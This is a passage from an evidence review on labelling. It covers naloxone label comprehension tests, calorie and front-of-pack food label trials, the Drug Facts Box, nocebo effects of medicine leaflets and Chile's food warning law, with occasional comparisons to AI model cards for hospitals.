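| Call 911 immediately | 90.3% |
| Repeat the dose every few minutes if needed | 93.8% |
| Stay until help arrives | 91.1% |
| The first three steps together | 81.1% |
| All five steps | 74.6% |

The average score for the five steps was 94%, but a quarter of participants failed to describe the whole sequence. Different people missed different steps, so more people failed the sequence than any one step. Seven people were marked wrong on the first three steps because they would have given the drug before checking their friend. Among participants with low literacy, only 67.5% got the first three steps right.

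The FDA considered calling 911 the most important step, because naloxone alone may not save the person. Of the 69 people who failed this step, 25 didn't mention calling at all. The other 44 said they would call, but only after waiting or depending on whether their friend woke up. The label missed the FDA's 90% target for this step, because the lower end of the margin of error had to reach 90% and was 87.9%.

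The FDA accepted the label anyway, noting that the result was close, the marking was strict, and some of the 69 had mentioned calling 911 in answer to other questions. In a briefing document for a later naloxone product, FDA (2023) describes such thresholds as targets to weigh against the drug's other risks and benefits. Answering questions in a quiet room with the label in hand is much easier than helping a friend who has stopped breathing, and the document notes that these tests measure "comprehension, and not behavior".

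A good overall result on a comprehension test can hide a serious misunderstanding. Yang and colleagues report that, in a test of a label for a non-prescription contraceptive pill, at least 95% of the 163 participants understood 10 of the 11 main points. The exception was the warning for people who have had a blood clot, which 89% understood. For those people, it is the most important sentence on the label. A test of model cards could hide a similar problem if it gave the list of unsuitable uses no more weight than the licence or the version number.

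### Whether extra text gets in the way

Researchers have cut or added text to test whether too much information makes readers understand less, and the results are mixed. Many critics of long leaflets believe in this effect, which is known as information overload.

The largest trial in Yang and colleagues' review partly supports the idea. Boudewyns, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 1,397 adults to read a four-page Medication Guide or one of two one-page versions, one with the information in bubbles and the other resembling the label on a non-prescription medicine. Readers of either short version understood more than readers of the guide. But they did no better when they had to apply the information to a decision, so the extra understanding may have been of little practical use. The two short versions did about equally well, which suggests that layout mattered less than what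 they had in common, though that included simpler organisation as well as fewer words.

Adding text is a more direct test, because researchers can leave the rest of the document unchanged. In an online experiment with 1,119 adults, extra written explanation reduced people's understanding of side effects. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* (2018) reports a similar result from a randomised survey, which asked how many people get each of four side effects while taking a medicine. Among participants given a short table called a drug facts box, 68% to 76% answered correctly, depending on the side effect. Among those who also received instructions for reading the box, 53% to 56% did. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

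Readers did far better with either version than with the standard leaflet, where at most 11% answered correctly. The format therefore made a much bigger difference than the added instructions did.

Some additions help readers find or understand information. Readers found more with the revised EU template, which had 24 second-level headings instead of 16. In a study of warning labels by Wolf and colleagues, patients with low literacy had about three times the odds of interpreting a simplified warning correctly when it also had an icon. *Comprehensibility of a personalized medication overview compared to usual-care prescription drug labels* describes an online experiment with 604 Dutch adults. Some saw only the instructions on the medicine box, and others also got a sheet that listed all their medicines and how to use them. For advice on using a Parkinson's medicine, the average share of correct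 answers was 3% without the sheet and 83% with it. The gap is so large that people without the sheet probably couldn't see the advice or overlooked it. If so, the experiment tested whether people could find the advice more than it tested the effect of length.

In a comparison with 80 people, adding a summary of key points to the top of a leaflet didn't help readers find or understand the information, although they liked having it.

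The effect of added text seems to depend more on whether it helps readers find and use a fact than on its length. These results don't support a general rule that more words mean less understanding. Few of the trials changed length alone, and a short document can look better than it is if the test covers only the facts it still contains. A patient with an unusual condition, or a hospital with unusual patients, may need a fact the writer cut.

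The tests could also understate the harm of long leaflets, because they don't count people who wouldn't even start reading a leaflet of several thousand words.

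## Trials of whether labels change what people choose

Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing label readers with non-readers, because chance decides who sees the label. They show that food labels change what people buy, but only slightly when people shop and eat normally. The effects are much larger in laboratories and questionnaires. For medicines, most of the evidence on choosing between products comes from asking people to imagine the choice.

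### Calorie labels

The main summary of this research is *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food*, published in January 2025 by Cochrane, an international network that reviews health research. The review covers 25 studies that measured what people selected or ate with and without calorie labels. Eighteen were randomised trials, one used an assignment method that was not quite random, and six followed places that introduced labels.

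Thirteen of the studies took place in restaurants or cafeterias, three in supermarkets and nine in laboratories, some of which imitated a real setting. Most tested a plain calorie count on a menu. Eighteen covered mainly well-off people, so the results are a poor guide to how labels affect people on low incomes.

| Outcome | Randomised studies | Average change for a 600-calorie meal | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
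|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories selected | 16, with 9,850 people | 11 fewer (1.8%) | about 5 to 15 fewer | High |
| Calories eaten | 8, with 2,134 people | 35 fewer (5.9%) | about 10 to 60 fewer | Low |

The reviewers pooled the studies in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's meals normally vary. Selection fell by 0.06 of a standard deviation (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08) and consumption by 0.19 (0.05 to 0.33). A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The reviewers converted the averages into calories, and the intervals in the table are converted the same way.

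The estimated reduction in what people eat was three times the reduction in what they order, which would be surprising if real. Diners can leave food on the plate, but the gap may also come from how the studies were done. Most of those that measured eating were short laboratory sessions, and some gave too little detail about their methods. The result for selection is more robust, because it barely changed when the reviewers kept only the most reliable studies, or only those in which people paid for the food.

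Cochrane's previous review, *Nutritional labelling to promote healthier consumption and purchasing of food or drinks* (2018), had a larger estimate but much weaker evidence. Three restaurant trials with 1,877 people suggested that diners bought 47 fewer calories per meal (interval 15 to 78). The reviewers rated this evidence low quality. In eight laboratory trials, people ate 50 fewer calories on average, but the interval ran from 104 fewer to 4 more, so the labels might have had no effect.

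The new estimate for selection is less than a quarter of the old one and lies outside the old interval. The two aren't fully comparable, because the 2018 estimate came only from restaurants, but the most likely reason for the drop is that three small, weak trials had exaggerated the effect. Although the estimated effect is now smaller, the better evidence makes it more certain that calorie labels work.

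### Whether 11 calories matter

The reviewers think such a small effect could still improve public health. Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption* cites a UK government estimate that 90% of people in England aged 20 to 40 will gain up to 9 kilograms over ten years, and that eating 24 fewer calories a day would prevent this.

At 11 calories saved per labelled meal, someone who eats three a day would save 33 calories a day and pass that mark. But someone who eats one labelled restaurant meal a week would save less than 2 calories a day. The effect labels could have therefore depends heavily on how much of people's food carries them.

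Tom Sanders, a retired professor of nutrition at King's College London, doubts that the effect would change people's weight. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review on calorie labelling and food choices*, he argues that the body compensates for small changes in intake, and that people lose weight only if they cut well over 200 calories a day for a long time. He treats the 35 calories as a daily saving, although the review's figure is for one meal. Three such meals would save 105 calories a day, which is still well below his threshold.

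This disagreement comes from different views of how people gain weight. The government estimate assumes that small daily surpluses add up over years, so removing a small surplus helps. Sanders thinks people usually gain weight in bursts, such as at Christmas, and that a label that cuts a few calories from an ordinary lunch would do little to prevent those. Short trials can't settle this because they don't track people's weight or what they eat later in the week.

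The average also doesn't show how many people change their choices. A drop of 11 calories could mean that every diner chooses a slightly smaller meal, or that one in 20 switches to a dish with 220 fewer calories and the rest ignore the label. Something closer to the second pattern seems more plausible, since many people don't look at nutrition information. In that case, a few people might benefit noticeably and a few might be harmed, but the reviewers found too little data on people at risk of eating disorders to tell.

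Keith Frayn, a metabolism researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that the trials probably understate the effect of labels, because food companies may cut calories once they have to display them. Studies of laws that require labels across a whole market can detect such cuts, which trials in a single restaurant can't.

### Four labels in French supermarkets

In 2016 France was deciding which front-of-pack label to endorse, and its health authorities asked researchers to test four candidates in real stores. *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial. The researchers randomly chose 60 supermarkets from three chains, tested each label in ten of them, and left the other 20 without labels.

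For ten weeks, research assistants stuck 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products in four categories: fresh prepared foods (such as pizza), pastries, breads, and canned meals. Leaflets and signs in the aisles explained the label. EU law allowed manufacturers to refuse, but 29 firms and all three chains agreed to take part.

The researchers then used loyalty-card records to compare the purchases of about 172,000 shoppers with their purchases in the same weeks of 2015. They left out the first four weeks, when some products still had no labels, so the results don't reflect shoppers' initial curiosity. They also subtracted the change in the stores without labels, which removed trends that affected all the stores.

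Interviewers also surveyed shoppers in 20 of the stores before and during the trial. They asked whether shoppers had noticed the labels and asked them to rank three similar foods by nutritional quality. Before the trial, shoppers ranked the foods using the nutrition table on the back of the package. During the trial, shoppers in stores with labels used the label on the front.

| Label | What it showed | Shoppers who noticed it | Change in correct rankings, compared with unlabelled stores | Purchases of the healthiest third of products |
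|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One grade from A to E, on a colour scale | 48% | up 36 points | up 14% |
| SENS | One coloured triangle, with advice on how often or how much to eat | 46% | up 18 points | no clear change |
| Nutri-Couleurs | Amounts of each nutrient, coloured green, amber or red | 31% | down 30 points | up 8%, possibly by chance |
| Nutri-Repère | Amounts of each nutrient, with blue bars | 37% | down 37 points | no clear change |

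Nutri-Score did best, increasing purchases of healthier products by 14%. People bought few of these products to begin with, so the increase amounts to only roughly one extra purchase for every 12 shoppers over six weeks. Nutri-Score had no clear effect on purchases of the least healthy third, although shoppers could now identify those products easily.

Dubois and colleagues also scored each shopper's purchases on a British scale from −15, the healthiest, to 40. Nutri-Score improved the average by 0.142 points, or 2.5%. If the label had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten (p = 0.097), so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. None of the other three labels had a significant effect on this score either.

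The survey suggests that how well shoppers understand a label is a poor guide to how it will affect their choices. Nutri-Score raised the share of shoppers who ranked the three foods correctly from 56% to 89%, yet barely changed what people bought. SENS also improved the rankings, and about as many shoppers noticed it, but it had no clear effect on purchases. Nutri-Couleurs made people worse at ranking the foods but still ranked second for its effect on purchases, though the differences between some of the labels were too small to be sure of their order.

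The trial also supplied some of the evidence on calories in Cochrane's 2025 review, which used the results for Nutri-Couleurs and Nutri-Repère, the two labels that display calories. Nesta, a British innovation charity, searched the review for real-world trials on packaged food and found only this one. Nesta converts the two labels' pooled effect into 9 fewer calories per meal, close to the review's overall figure of 11, and multiplies by three meals to get 27 fewer calories a day. That assumes labels would affect everything people eat as much as they affected four kinds of processed food.

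### The same labels in a laboratory

Crosetto, Lacroix and colleagues tested the same four labels in a laboratory study that Dubois and colleagues use for comparison. Participants chose a day's food for their household from a paper catalogue of 290 products. They then unexpectedly had to choose again, with a label on every product. The researchers required participants to buy some of what they had picked so that their choices had real consequences.

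| Label | Improvement in the laboratory, in points | Improvement in supermarkets, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | 2.65 | 0.14 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 1.40 | 0.12 |
| Nutri-Repère | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| SENS | 0.81 | 0.06 |

On average, the laboratory effects were 17 times as large as those in the other study. Both studies ranked Nutri-Score first and Nutri-Couleurs second, so the laboratory study predicted which label works best reasonably well but greatly overestimated how well it works.

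Several differences could explain the gap. The laboratory participants had seen the same catalogue without labels a few minutes earlier, so the labels were the obvious thing to react to. They also knew researchers were studying their choices, and people may choose healthier food when someone is watching. Every product in the catalogue had a label, whereas many supermarket products had none. The laboratory study also covered only a single day's food, while the supermarket shoppers had weeks to go back to their habits. The two studies can't show how much each difference mattered.

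The gap matters for policy because Egnell and colleagues used the laboratory results to estimate that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths a year in France, or 3.4% of deaths from diet-related diseases. Dubois and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with their own much smaller effects. The new estimate might still be above zero, because even a small improvement across a whole diet can affect health.

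Dubois and colleagues describe two other studies with a similar pattern. In a 2015 meta-analysis of calorie labels on menus, people chose 18 fewer calories per meal in laboratory and online studies, but only 8 fewer in restaurants, where the difference could have been chance. In a trial, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues gave 1,357 shoppers nutrition labels through a smartphone app. After four weeks, the labels had made no significant difference to the nutritional quality of their groceries.

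The same problem would affect an experiment in which hospital staff read a model card and then say how they would use the model. They would know that the experiment was about the card, and they would have no contract, deadline or existing system that gave them a reason to disregard it.

### A table of benefits and harms

The Drug Facts Box has had the largest effects of any label on choices between products. This one-page table lists how many people had each good or bad outcome with and without a medicine. Schwartz and Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth, designed it because patients and doctors often can't find out how well a medicine works. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) reports that only 13% of the magazine advertisements they had studied gave any figures on benefits. Medication Guides name the condition that a medicine treats but don't otherwise discuss its benefits.

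Advertisements can mislead even when they give figures. One for Lipitor, a cholesterol medicine, claimed that it "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". Over four years, the risk had fallen from 2.8% to 1.5%. The claim is accurate, but patients need the two percentages to judge whether the benefit is worth the side effects.

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomised trials of the Drug Facts Box in 2009. Participants were aged 35 to 70 and answered questions by mail, according to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website. Everyone received advertisements for two medicines. One group's advertisements came with the usual fine print, and the other group's came with Drug Facts Boxes.

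In the first trial, 231 people compared two heartburn medicines, one of which was clearly more effective. Woloshin says in WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* that 68% of those who saw the boxes chose the better medicine, compared with about 30% of those who saw the usual advertisements. In the second trial, 219 people looked at two medicines for preventing heart disease. Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of those with the boxes correctly judged how much one of the medicines reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of the others. Of those without the boxes, 65% overestimated the benefits by a factor of ten or more.

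These effects are very large, but they don't show that the box would change as many real prescriptions. Participants answered a questionnaire, which didn't determine what they took. In practice a doctor chooses the medicine, and price or insurance may rule out the better one. The French trial shows how much an effect can shrink when people make real choices in ordinary conditions.

The trials also don't isolate the effect of the box's design. One group got figures on how well the medicines worked and the other mostly didn't, so the trials largely tested the effect of having that information. This is still useful, because someone who wants the more effective medicine can't reliably choose it from a document that leaves out effectiveness, however clear the writing is. Schwartz and Woloshin also have a possible financial interest, since they founded and own shares in a company, Informulary.

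A later online trial of about 3,000 people tested a simpler intervention by giving some of them short explanations, for example that a newer medicine isn't always a better one. Henry (2011), in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*, reports that these explanations helped people choose safer and more effective medicines. In the same study, 39% of participants believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" medicines. People who believe this have little reason to look for figures on effectiveness, so correcting the belief could make other information more useful.

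### Leaflets and how people take their medicines

In 1979 the FDA proposed requiring a patient leaflet with most prescription medicines. The FDA received about 1,500 comments. Consumers generally supported the plan, while many doctors, pharmacists and manufacturers opposed it, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug Product Labeling; Medication Guide Requirements* (1995). The agency adopted the rule in 1980 and later withdrew it, arguing that private organisations could inform patients without the rule.

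During this debate, the research institute RAND ran a large set of trials for the FDA to find out how different leaflets affect patients' knowledge, attitudes and behaviour (Kanouse, Berry and colleagues, 1981, *Design of the Prescription Drug Information Study*). RAND ran three studies on the antibiotic erythromycin. According to RAND's *Informing Patients About Drugs*, the researchers varied six features of the leaflet: how specific the instructions were, how much it explained, its writing style, how strongly it emphasised risks, its format and its length.

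Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned for leaflets, cited RAND's summary report to argue that people can understand written information about medicines and benefit from it. Later research supports the claim about understanding more strongly than the claim about benefit. The Cochrane review *Written information about individual medicines for patients* covers 25 trials with 4,788 people. Leaflets improved knowledge in 6 of the 12 trials that measured it, while the results for behaviour were mixed. Most of the trials were of poor quality, so they may have missed real effects or reported false ones.

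One older trial did find a large change in behaviour. Ley, Jain and Skilbeck randomly assigned 80 patients with anxiety and 80 with depression to receive one of three versions of a leaflet about their medicine or no leaflet. Suitably written leaflets cut the average medication error rate from 15% to 4%. The result depended on how difficult the leaflet was to read, so handing out just any leaflet might not have helped. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the 160 patients were split into four groups.

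Yang and colleagues found no comparable evidence for leaflets written under regulators' rules, so the leaflets patients now receive may not reduce errors as much.

### Symptoms from reading about symptoms

Opponents of the 1979 plan also argued that leaflets would cause side effects "through suggestion". Doctors call this the nocebo effect, in which a person feels unwell because they expect a medicine to harm them. If leaflets often do this, more reading could make some patients worse off.

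Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2018), in *Positively framed risk information in patient information leaflets reduces side effect reporting*, tested whether the wording of risks in a leaflet affects the side effects people report. They gave 203 healthy volunteers in London a leaflet and a placebo tablet, which they described as a well-known medicine sold without prescription. The standard leaflet used phrases such as "Common, 1 in 10 people will be affected". The positively framed leaflet described the same risk as "Uncommon, 90% of people will not be affected".

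An hour later, 54.5% of people with the standard leaflet blamed the tablet for at least one symptom, compared with 39.2% of those with the positive wording. The tablet couldn't have caused these symptoms chemically. The total number and severity of the symptoms people blamed on it did not differ significantly between the groups. The wording may have changed how people explained a headache or tiredness they would have had anyway, rather than how ill they felt.

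That would still matter outside a laboratory, because a patient who blames a headache on a medicine may stop taking it. This was the only placebo trial in Yang and colleagues' review. Everyone in it read about side effects, so it can't show whether reading a leaflet causes more symptoms than reading nothing. The positive version gave the share of people who don't get side effects instead of the share who do, but it also replaced "common" with "uncommon", and either change could have made the difference.

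Prediger, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Nocebo effects of a simplified package leaflet compared to unstandardised oral information*, studied 102 people in Cologne who were taking ibuprofen after orthopaedic surgery. One group received the standard EU leaflet. Another received a simplified version, which gave only the extra side effects that ibuprofen caused compared with a placebo. The third group received no leaflet, only the hospital's usual spoken advice, which included little about side effects.

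Eight of the 34 patients given the standard leaflet reported side effects (24%), compared with 6 of the 35 given the simplified one (17%) and 4 of the 33 given no leaflet (12%). A nocebo effect would produce this order, but the numbers are far too small to establish one (p = 0.47). Only 52 of the 69 patients who received a leaflet read it. Prediger and colleagues designed the study as a pilot to check whether a larger trial was feasible.

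An earlier trial, *Does Patient Education Cause Side Effects?* (Howland, Baker and Poe, 1990), found no sign of harm. Doctors treated 98 adults with erythromycin and told only some of them about its side effects. Of the informed patients, 8% felt that the medicine bothered them, as did 10% of the others, and both groups followed their treatment equally well. This study was also small and could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

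These trials give reasonable evidence that wording affects which symptoms people blame on a medicine, but they don't give a good estimate of how many patients feel worse because they read a leaflet. They don't justify withholding warnings, because a patient who doesn't know that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding may ignore the early signs. Prediger and colleagues' simplified leaflet kept the serious risks and removed complaints that were just as common with a placebo, which might reduce false alarms without hiding real risks.

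### What the more effective labels had in common

None of these trials varied one label feature at a time across both food and medicines, so comparing the trials can only suggest why some labels worked better than others.

Labels seem to change more choices when they help people compare options that really differ. The Drug Facts Boxes showed figures for two medicines in the same format, and one medicine was clearly better. In the French trial, Nutri-Score had its largest effect on fresh prepared foods, where the healthiest and least healthy products were furthest apart. It had no measurable benefit for breads, which were all fairly similar. But this pattern comes from only four kinds of food. Nikolova and Inman looked for it in eight categories when a retailer added nutrition scores to its shelves, and didn't find it.

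Some documents also make comparison harder than others. A hospital choosing between two sepsis predictors would have to put their model cards side by side, and could compare the results only if both developers had run similar tests on similar patients.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving people a judgement works better than giving them raw figures. Nutri-Score, which gives a single grade, led to healthier purchases than Nutri-Repère, which gives amounts. But SENS, which also sums up a food in one symbol, did no better than Nutri-Repère. Dubois and colleagues found no significant difference in purchases between the two summary labels and the two detailed ones. They also cite a meta-analysis by Ikonen and colleagues in which labels that rate each nutrient separately had a somewhat larger effect on healthy choices than labels with one overall score.

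The Drug Facts Box gives plain figures instead of a grade, and people chose better with them, probably because they had only two options and time to read. A table may also work well for someone comparing two products at a desk, but a shopper facing dozens of pizzas may need a grade. A grade also fixes in advance how much each property counts, which is convenient for a shopper but could mislead a buyer with unusual needs.

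Timing probably matters too, although none of these trials tested the same label before and after a decision. The calorie counts on menus, grades on packages and boxes in the mailed questionnaires were all in front of people as they chose. That isn't enough to produce a large effect, since the French labels were on the shelf too and about half the shoppers or more didn't notice them. But a document that arrives after a choice can't affect it. A package leaflet usually comes too late to affect which medicine a patient gets, and a hospital that first sees a model card after signing the contract can add safeguards but has already chosen the model.

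## Studies of food markets after labels became compulsory

A law requiring a label on every package in a country gives manufacturers much more reason to change their recipes than a short trial in a few stores does. But researchers studying such a law cannot compare shoppers who see the label with a randomly chosen group who don't.

### Separating a label from a trend

The Nutrition Facts panel became compulsory in the United States in 1994, and the share of packaged foods with a nutrition label rose from about 66% to 99%. In a federal health survey, adult obesity rose from 18% in 1995 to 23% in 2003. The panel probably didn't cause this, because obesity had been rising since the 1980s. Obesity might have risen faster without the panel, so the increase doesn't prove that the panel was useless.

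To measure a label's effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. One method is to extend the earlier sales trend and measure how far actual sales depart from it. Another is to find a similar group that the law didn't affect and subtract its change from the change in the affected group. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession.

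Before 1994, nutrition labels on salad dressing were voluntary. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found that every low-fat dressing had one, while most of the fattier dressings didn't. The unlabeled dressings still varied widely in fat. This only partly fits the theory that shoppers treat a missing label as a bad sign, which pushes all but the fattiest brands to add one. Supermarket records showed that the fattiest dressings lost significant sales once they had to carry a label.

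The law gave shoppers little new information about low-fat dressings, so a drop in sales of the fattiest dressings is what we would expect if labels affected choices. A growing fashion for low-fat food could also have caused that drop. When labels were voluntary, food companies were in a similar position to many AI developers, who have the most reason to publish test results when the results are good.

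Variyam (2008), in *Do nutrition labels improve dietary outcomes?*, studied whole diets and used restaurant food, which the law exempted from labelling, as the comparison. As an example with invented numbers, label readers might get 2 grams more fibre than other people per 1,000 calories of store-bought food, and 1.5 grams more per 1,000 calories of restaurant food. If so, the 1.5 grams would reflect what kind of people read labels, because restaurant food had none, and only the remaining half gram could come from reading them.

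With this method, Variyam found small effects on fibre and iron intake, and none on intake of total calories, fat, saturated fat, cholesterol or sodium. The method would understate the effect if people also applied what they had learned from labels when they ate out. The two studies are still compatible, because someone who gives up a fatty dressing may get the same amount of fat from other foods.

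### Calorie counts in restaurant chains

Petimar and colleagues studied 104 fast-food restaurants in Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi that added calorie counts to their menus in April 2017, a year before the national rule. CTV News' *Fast food calorie info only cuts intake temporarily* reports that customers at first bought 60 fewer calories per order, with side dishes and desserts accounting for about 40 of the 60. After a year, the reduction had shrunk to 23 calories per order.

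These estimates depend heavily on the assumed trend, because the study had no comparison group. *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals*, which covers the same restaurants for another year, reports that the unadjusted average order fell from 1,486 calories before the labels to 1,483 in the following year and 1,465 in the year after that. The apparent fading of the effect could also depend partly on what the researchers assumed people would have bought without the labels.

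Rummo, Mijanovich and colleagues (2023), in *Menu Labeling and Calories Purchased in Restaurants*, studied 474 Taco Bell restaurants in places that required calorie counts before the national rule. They compared each one with a weighted mix of similar restaurants without calorie counts.

Between 3 and 24 months after the labels appeared, the average order shrank by 0.8 calories at the labelled restaurants and grew by 23.9 at the comparison restaurants. The estimated effect of the labels is the difference, a reduction of 24.7 calories, or about 2.4% of an order. The effect didn't fade; it was 22 calories in the first year and 25 in the second. That 2.4% is close to the 1.8% reduction in calories selected in the trials Cochrane reviewed.

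Taco Bell's menu was the same everywhere, so any new recipes would have reached both groups. The 25-calorie difference should therefore mostly reflect changes in what customers ordered. But 450 of the 474 restaurants were in California, and the other 24 showed almost no effect (1.8 fewer calories, with a confidence interval from 7.1 fewer to 3.5 more). The overall result is therefore mainly evidence about California's law, and something else that changed in the state at the time could have contributed to it.

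Restaurants also responded, but only through new dishes. *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants* (Grummon, Petimar and colleagues, 2021) followed 59 chains from 2012 to 2019. The chains didn't change the calories in their existing dishes, but dishes introduced after labelling had on average 113 fewer calories (about 25%) than dishes introduced before it. How much this matters depends on how many customers order the new dishes. The full version of Cochrane's latest review, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), didn't assess such industry responses.

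### What Chilean households bought

Besides requiring black warnings on packages, Chile's law banned the sale of labelled products in schools and restricted advertising of them to children. In mid-2018 a second phase lowered the thresholds for a warning and banned all daytime television advertising of labelled products. For solid foods, the sugar threshold fell from 22.5 grams per 100 grams to 15, and a third phase cut it to 10 in 2019.

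Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024), in *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, studied the monthly purchases of 2,844 urban households from July 2013 to June 2019. They extended the trend from the three years before the law and compared it with what households bought afterward.

| Total purchases per person, compared with the earlier trend | First phase (2016–18) | Second phase (2018–19) |
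|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 17.6% less | 20.2% less |
| Sodium | 11.6% less | 13.8% less |
| Saturated fat | 8.6% less | 9.6% less |
| Calories | 8.8% fewer | 8.3% fewer |

In the second phase, households bought 36 fewer calories per person per day, and about two-thirds of the reduction came from drinks. Richer and poorer households cut their calories by similar amounts.

The evidence is stronger for drinks than for food. When Taillie and colleagues estimated the pre-law trend from 18 months of data instead of 36, the reduction in calories from food was no longer statistically significant, while the reduction from drinks became smaller but remained significant.

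The study also found that sugar purchased from products "high in" sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories fell by 37% in the second phase. This figure combines changes in shopping with changes in recipes, because the researchers applied the law's final thresholds to every year. A juice could leave the "high in" group because its maker had cut the sugar, even if the same families went on buying it.

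### Cereals that shoppers had misjudged

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) examined how the first phase affected breakfast cereals, using the purchases of 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. Of 94 cereals, 55 received a warning for calories, and 21 of those received another for sugar.

Sales of labelled cereals fell by 26% compared with unlabelled ones, and the gap lasted until the data ended in March 2018. Sales of labelled cereals probably fell by less than 26% in absolute terms, because each shopper who switched to an unlabelled cereal widened the gap both by lowering labelled sales and by raising unlabelled sales.

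To find out what shoppers had believed before the warnings, the researchers surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had a similar food market but no warnings yet. People's estimates of sugar matched the real amounts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for calories was only 0.26.

Barahona and colleagues then grouped the labelled cereals by how many calories people had thought each cereal contained. Cereals that people already considered high in calories lost some sales at first, but the effect faded after six months. Sales of cereals that people had considered fairly low in calories fell by about 40% compared with unlabelled cereals, and these losses lasted.

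A warning changes beliefs most when it contradicts them. Suppose a shopper thinks a granola has 330 calories per 100 grams, with a standard deviation of 20. She then learns from a warning that it has more than 350. If she updates her belief by the rules of probability, her estimate rises by about 30 calories. If she thinks a chocolate cereal has 390 calories, with the same standard deviation, the same warning raises her estimate by only about 1 calorie.

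Soft drinks fit this explanation. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), which extends the research to all food categories, reports that people's estimates of the sugar in soft drinks were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.94. Sales of labelled soft drinks fell by only about 10% compared with unlabelled ones. But beliefs may not be the only reason the fall was small. Soft drinks come in sugary and diet versions with little in between, so they have fewer close substitutes than cereals do, and people may also mind sugar less in a soft drink.

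### Dividing the effect between shoppers and manufacturers

Shoppers switched cereals at the same time as manufacturers changed prices and recipes, so sales figures alone can't show how much each contributed. Barahona, Otero and Otero therefore built a model of the cereal market and fitted it to the data. In the model, shoppers choose the cereal that seems best to them after weighing three things:

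value of a cereal = taste − (*a* × price) − (*b* × expected sugar and calories)

Here *a* is how much a shopper cares about price and *b* is how much they care about health. Shoppers can't observe the sugar and calories directly, so they rely on expectations, which a warning changes, as in the granola example. The researchers estimated *a* from price changes caused by the cost of corn, wheat and oats. They estimated *b* by comparing sales of cereals whose labels should have changed beliefs by different amounts.

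Manufacturers in the model choose the prices and recipes that earn them the most profit. They can avoid a warning by replacing sugar or other ingredients without changing the taste, but this raises their costs. For cereals that moved just below a threshold, the extra cost averaged 4.4% of the average price of cereal. A manufacturer benefits from paying it if the warning would have reduced its sales enough.

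The researchers first simulated the market without labels. They then added the labels and let manufacturers respond in stages.

| What changes in the simulation | Average yearly gain per shopper |
|---|---|
| Labels appear, but manufacturers do nothing | $0.27 |
| Manufacturers also change prices | $0.25 |
| Manufacturers also change recipes | $0.46 |

The gain combines health, price and taste in a single dollar figure, calculated from what the cereals contain, not what shoppers believe they contain. Shoppers' switching accounts for 27 of the 46 cents, or 59%, and manufacturers' responses add the other 19. New recipes increased the gain considerably, while price changes reduced it slightly because unlabelled cereals became more expensive.

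The extra health benefit from new recipes came from cutting calories, not sugar. Manufacturers cut the sugar in some cereals to just below the threshold, which removed their warnings. These cereals raised the average sugar content of unlabelled cereals, which cancelled out the benefit of the cuts.

In the model, manufacturers change recipes because they expect shoppers to avoid warnings, so the 19 cents attributed to manufacturers also depends on shoppers. The model assumes that the new recipes taste the same as the old ones, which would overstate the gain if shoppers disliked them. The full 46 cents is only 1.8% of what people spent on cereal, and 8% of what they would gain if they knew exactly what every cereal contained.

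### Which recipes manufacturers changed

Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, suggest in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that compulsory labels may at first affect manufacturers more than shoppers. The results for cereals in Chile don't support this as a general rule, since more than half the gain came from shoppers' switching, though other products fit it better.

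Barahona and colleagues (2025) found that Walmart customers bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar after the law. They then recalculated the purchases using each product's 2016 recipe. Purchases still became healthier, so shoppers must have changed what they chose, but the improvement was smaller than with the actual recipes.

Shoppers mostly switched between similar products. Cereals made up 9.9% of spending on breakfast foods both before and after the law, so people didn't give up cereal for eggs or fruit. This limits what warnings can do in categories such as chocolate, where every product carries a warning.

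Manufacturers changed far more recipes for some types of food than for others. By 2018, nearly all the yoghurts that had exceeded the sugar threshold had dropped below it, compared with fewer than 10% of the cookies. A cheap sweetener can replace sugar in yoghurt or juice, but sugar also gives a cookie bulk, and the cookie may crumble without it.

Manufacturers didn't return to their old recipes after the law became familiar. For *Changes in the critical nutrient content of packaged foods and beverages*, Rebolledo, Ferrer-Rosende and colleagues (2025) photographed packages in Santiago supermarkets between 2015 and 2020 and checked the best-selling products against the law's final limits.

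| Best-selling products over at least one final limit | Before the law | After the first phase | After the second phase | After the third phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid foods | 80.5% | 76.2% | 70.4% | 66.8% |
| Liquids | 51.9% | 33.7% | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| All products | 70.8% | 63.4% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

Some of this decline may come from new products replacing old ones, because the researchers recorded whatever was on sale each year. But Barahona and colleagues, who tracked individual products, also found that manufacturers cut sugar further as the limits became stricter, mainly in drinks and yoghurt. Half of the best-selling products still exceeded at least one limit in 2020.

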